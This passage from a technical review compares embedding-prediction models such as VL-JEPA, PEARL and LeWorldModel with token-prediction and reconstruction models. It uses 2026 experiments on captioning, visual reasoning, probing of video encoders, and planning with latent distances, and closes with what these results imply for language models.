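In a simulated robot task, researchers can compare a model's hidden state with the true position and speed of every part, which the simulator records. They have no such independent record of what a hidden state should contain when the model works with text. Simulated tasks can therefore show whether a model that predicts embeddings keeps the information it needs to predict later events, and whether a planner can use that information. But most of these experiments compare embedding prediction with image reconstruction. The comparisons with token prediction come from models that describe videos or answer questions about pictures.

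### Embedding targets against token targets

In *VL-JEPA*, Chen, Shukor and colleagues (2026) train a model to predict a single vector for a whole piece of text, such as a video caption. A vision encoder processes the video, a predictor computes the vector, and a separate decoder turns it into words when someone needs them. The vector has to hold the content of the entire caption before the decoder produces the first word.

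A controlled experiment compared the embedding model with an ordinary vision-language model trained to write captions token by token. Both models used the same frozen vision encoder, data, batch size and learning-rate schedule, but the embedding model had about 0.5 billion trainable parameters instead of 1 billion. In the table, the caption score is CIDEr, which measures overlap with reference captions, and accuracy is the share of videos for which the right label was among the model's top five.

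| Training examples | Captions, embedding targets | Captions, token targets | Accuracy, embedding targets | Accuracy, token targets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 million | 1.23 | 1.35 | 14.9% | 14.0% |
| 15 million | 14.8 | 7.1 | 41.0% | 27.2% |

The advantage is large, but it may not come only from predicting embeddings. VL-JEPA's usual loss also pushes each prediction away from the vectors of other texts in the batch. In a separate test with a frozen text encoder, this loss gave a classification accuracy of 23.3%, while losses that only measured the distance to the correct vector gave 13.5% to 16.5%. Next-token training includes a similar contrast between right and wrong answers. The classification test, unlike the caption scores, also favours the embedding model, because choosing the label with the nearest vector is close to what its loss trains it to do.

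On long videos, the model can wait to produce text until its predicted vector changes. This matched the quality of the same model decoding once per second, with about 2.85 times fewer decoding operations. Both methods use the embedding model, so the figure doesn't measure a saving over token prediction. The embedding and token models took about the same time to produce a single caption.

The captions describe what the video already shows, so the experiment doesn't test whether the model predicts later events. Chen and colleagues did not evaluate reasoning, tool use or agent tasks, where they say token models currently excel.

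PEARL, the method in *Multimodal Latent Reasoning via Predictive Embeddings*, comes closer to trajectory information. It learns from examples in which an expert answers a question about a picture in several steps, for instance by cropping the picture and reasoning about the result. As in LLM-JEPA, the model learns to predict one embedding from another. It uses the embedding of the picture and question to predict the embedding of the expert's whole sequence. PEARL keeps the next-token loss and adds the next-latent loss of Teoh and colleagues. After training, the model answers directly, without tools.

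The table gives accuracy for Qwen2.5-VL-7B on a visual search test and on MMVP, which tests sensitivity to small visual differences.

| Fine-tuning | Visual search | MMVP |
|---|---|---|
| None | 78.5% | 66.7% |
| Crops, next-token loss only | 79.1% | 65.7% |
| Crops, PEARL without the next-latent loss | 80.1% | 69.3% |
| Crops, PEARL | 81.5% | 73.5% |
| Four kinds of tool, next-token loss only | 42.4% | 36.7% |
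| Four kinds of tool, PEARL | 73.8% | 75.3% |

With the crop data, PEARL correctly answered about five more of the 191 visual search questions than next-token training did, and about 23 more of the 300 MMVP questions. With four kinds of tool, its lead on visual search was 31 points, but it still scored below the model without fine-tuning, so the embedding loss mainly kept fine-tuning from lowering the score further.

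The test format may explain some of that damage. Models could use at most four tokens to answer, although the expert examples contained long written reasoning. A model that had learned to do its reasoning in written steps would do badly when it had to answer immediately. This would fit the argument about deferral, but the experiments don't show that PEARL's hidden states contain the expert's later steps. The only evidence about their content is a plot in which questions and expert sequences form matching clusters by task, and a model could produce those clusters by recognising only the type of task.

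### Embedding targets against reconstruction

Direct measurements of what an encoder keeps are less favourable to embedding prediction. In *Reconstruction vs. Prediction Pre-Training of Discrete Video Representations for Continuous Control*, Kosova and Croce (2026) trained two identical small encoders on videos of a simulated walking figure. One learned to reconstruct the pixels of its input, and the other learned to predict the embeddings of hidden regions. They then used linear probes to recover the figure's physical state, such as joint angles and speeds, and its current action. The table gives $R^2$, the share of variation a probe explains, and two measures of how well a trained predictor could forecast each encoder's representations.

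| Measure | Reconstruction | Embedding prediction |
|---|---|---|
| Physical state ($R^2$) | 0.78 | 0.47 |
| Action ($R^2$) | 0.44 | 0.23 |
| One-step prediction error | 0.19 | 0.21 |
| Growth of error in rollouts | 8.0 | 6.5 |

The last row gives a predictor's error when it continues from its own outputs, divided by its error when it receives the correct state at every step. Embedding prediction had the lower ratio, which fits the idea that it drops details that are hard to forecast. But the lower ratio does not establish that its distant predictions are more useful, since a representation with less information also leaves less to get wrong. Kosova and Croce did not test a planner.

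*A Generalization Theory for JEPA-Based World Models* (2026) used a simpler environment, where a point moves on a plane and the observations include unpredictable noise. Planning with predicted embeddings succeeded more often than planning with predicted observations as the noise increased and the goals moved further away. Discarding detail evidently helps when much of it is noise, and the clean videos of the walking figure probably contained little worth discarding.

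For recovering actions from large pretrained encoders, the type of prediction target seems to matter less than whether the model learned from video. Yeom, Kim and colleagues (2026) tested how well a probe could recover the action a robot took between two frames in *What Makes Video World Model Latents Action-Relevant*. V-JEPA 2, which predicts embeddings, reached an $R^2$ of 0.40, and VideoMAE, which predicts missing pixels, reached 0.46. Two encoders trained on still images were near zero.

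Yeom and colleagues then trained V-JEPA 2 further in two ways. Training it to identify the action between two frames raised its $R^2$ from 0.46 to 0.86 in a matched comparison. Training it to predict the next embedding from the current one and the action lowered it to 0.33. The second task supplies the action as an input, so it doesn't require the encoder to make the action recoverable from the frames. The information an embedding loss preserves therefore depends on the predictor's inputs.

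Some evidence from robot control points the other way. Nilaksh, Jha and colleagues (2026), in *Reconstruction or Semantics?*, trained the same kind of video-generating model on top of different encoders and had a robot policy act inside the generated videos. The policy succeeded in 34% of trials with V-JEPA 2.1 and in 17% to 24% with three reconstruction encoders. But it also succeeded in 33% with SigLIP 2, an encoder trained to match pictures with captions, so the advantage isn't specific to embedding prediction. The encoders also differ in size and training data.

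### Information that a planner cannot use

A probe learns how to read an encoder's vectors, while many planners use a fixed rule, the distance between two vectors. LeWorldModel, a small model that learns to predict its own next embedding from pixels and actions, is a typical case. Its planner works as follows:

1. It encodes the current image and an image of the goal.
2. It samples 300 sequences of actions and predicts the embedding that each would lead to.
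3. It scores each sequence by the squared distance from that embedding to the goal's, keeps the best 30, and samples new sequences close to them. It repeats this 30 times.
4. It carries out the resulting actions and plans again.

*The Objective Is the Bottleneck* (Singh, 2026) examined this planner in TwoRoom, where an agent has to pass through a door in a wall between two rooms. A linear probe recovered the agent's position from the embedding almost perfectly ($R^2=0.99$). But the average distance between embeddings hardly rose once two positions were more than about 80 units apart, and it fell slightly beyond 120 units. The planner could therefore improve its score by moving away from a distant goal. It reached 26% of goals 100 steps away, and in 26 of its 37 failures the agent ended up further from the goal than it had started.

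Singh then changed the score but not the model. The table compares the original score with two replacements, on Singh's own model and the one LeWorldModel's developers released. The second column shows how much more each score penalizes crossing the wall than covering the same distance within a room.

| Score | Extra cost of the wall | Goals reached, Singh's model | Goals reached, developers' model |
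|---|---|---|---|
| Squared distance between embeddings | −4% | 26% | 14% |
| Distance between positions read by a linear probe | 0% | 88% | 70% |
| Learned estimate of the steps between two states | +24% | 98% | 34% |

The embeddings contained nearly everything the planner needed, but in a form its score could not use. The best replacement for the score depended on the model. The learned estimate takes the wall into account, but it was unreliable with the developers' model, which predicts less accurately and whose predicted embeddings differ too much from those of real images. The linear probe was less affected by these errors.

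Singh also claims that models with more accurate one-step predictions planned worse over long distances. The figures don't support this, because of the three models measured, the one with the middle one-step prediction error planned worst. All the results come from one environment, with one training run per model.

A theorem in *Reinforced Planning with Latent World Models* (2026) helps explain why good prediction does not guarantee useful distances. If one goal differs from the current state by $(1,0)$ in embedding space and another by $(0,2)$, the first is closer. Multiplying the first coordinate of every embedding by four and adjusting the predictor to match leaves the predictions as exact as before, but the distances become 4 and 2, so the second goal is now closer. Hong's result about next-token predictions relies on the same freedom to rescale hidden states.

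LeWorldModel's training limits this kind of stretching because it pushes the embeddings to spread equally in all directions. *Latent World Models Should Plan with Distances Along the Latent Manifold* (2026) proposes another cause for the model's failures: the embeddings lie near a curved surface, but the planner measures distance in a straight line. Two embeddings can then be close by the planner's measure but far apart along the surface, like points on neighboring loops of a coiled rope.

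### When the score fails and when the prediction fails

A planner that looks only a few steps ahead can fail even with perfect predictions and true distances. *The Planning Limits of Latent World Models* (Alrasheed, Azam and Akhtar, 2026) replaced a simulated robot's learned predictor with the simulator itself and scored plans by the true distance of the hand and objects from their targets. With five-step plans, success fell from 92% for targets five steps away to 41% for targets twenty steps away. A robot may have to move its hand around an object before grasping it, which can increase the distance at first.

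The learned model reached 40% on the distant targets, almost as good as the simulator. On the robot's full tasks, planning all the way to the goal raised success from 30% to 47%, and using intermediate targets from an expert raised it to 76%. A predictor 81 times larger did not extend the distance over which the planner could rank actions reliably.

In other tasks, the problem is the prediction. *When Low Prediction Error Misleads Planning* (Min, Li et al., 2026) ranked the same 300 action sequences twice, once using the embeddings LeWorldModel predicted and once using the embeddings of the actual outcomes. Using the actual outcomes raised the rank correlation with true success from 0.46 to 0.98 for moving an arm to a target, and from 0.19 to 0.63 for pushing a block. For moving a cube, neither ranking was informative, so the embedding distance itself was a poor measure of success.

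Their analysis also shows why average prediction error can be a poor guide. Let $p_j$ and $z_j$ be the predicted and actual embeddings after plan $j$, and let $\bar p$ and $\bar z$ be their averages over $K$ plans. The error splits exactly:

$$\frac1K\sum_j\lVert p_j-z_j\rVert^2=\underbrace{\lVert\bar p-\bar z\rVert^2}_{\text{shared by all plans}}+\underbrace{\frac1K\sum_j\lVert(p_j-\bar p)-(z_j-\bar z)\rVert^2}_{\text{differences between plans}}$$

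A planner has to choose between plans, so errors in the predicted differences between them can matter more than a larger error that all plans share. The shared error was larger in 14 of 16 combinations of model and task, but in six of those 14, correcting only the differences improved the ranking of plans more than correcting only the shared error did. This isn't a general rule, since correcting the shared error worked better on two tasks in a separate test that carried out the chosen actions.

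Cheung and He (2026), in *One-Step Prediction Fidelity Is a Poor Proxy for Planning Performance*, trained LeWorldModel for longer to lower its one-step prediction error and measured planning success. In TwoRoom, the error fell by 93%, while planning success changed by −0.7 percentage points, with a 95% interval from −4.2 to +3.1. In the block-pushing task, the first extra pass over the data improved both error and planning success. Over the next four passes, the error fell by another 11%, and its correlation with planning success was −0.01.

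That near-zero correlation is weak evidence by itself, because the errors covered a narrow range and each evaluation used only 50 test runs. In the cube task, success varied by up to 26 points between evaluations of an unchanged model. But the TwoRoom result shows that a very large drop in prediction error can bring no detectable benefit.

The problem also appears outside robotics. *How You Move Tells What You'll Do* (Jun, Nguyen-Truong et al., 2026) predicts people's next actions in videos from head-mounted cameras. A predictor working with V-JEPA 2.1 embeddings did better when it was given the person's future head path. When it had to choose among possible paths by their distance to the goal embedding, it did worse than with no path. Two clips from the same recording were closer together than two clips of the same action from different recordings, so distance mostly measured how similar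 the scenes looked.

### What carries over to language

A language model's output layer and attention heads learn how to read its hidden states, much as Singh's replacement scores did. Unlike these planners, the model doesn't normally use a fixed distance to choose its output. The failures of distance in control therefore don't show that a language model can't use information about later text. They are a reason to be cautious about methods that search by distance between hidden states, and about studies that treat similar states or straight paths as signs of a good plan.

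The comparisons with reconstruction provide little evidence about next-token training, because an autoencoder receives the pixels it has to reproduce, while a next-token model has to predict a token it has not yet seen. So the walking-figure experiment is no reason to expect next-token models to hold more trajectory information than models that predict embeddings of text. It does show that a model trained with an embedding loss can discard information that later steps depend on.

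Outcomes are also less ambiguous in control than in text. The control models receive the actions, which leaves few possible outcomes, whereas most text is open to the averaging problem that Dinh and Vo describe. Chen and colleagues see an advantage in mapping different wordings, such as "the lamp is turned off" and "room will go dark", to nearby vectors. This suits captions better than rhymes, which depend on the exact words.

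The evidence closest to language therefore comes from VL-JEPA and PEARL, but both measure answer quality rather than what the hidden states contain. PEARL's training data would allow a more direct test, because some of its expert examples record the coordinates of every crop. A probe could be trained to predict those coordinates from the hidden state at the end of the question, both in a model trained with PEARL and in one trained only on next tokens.
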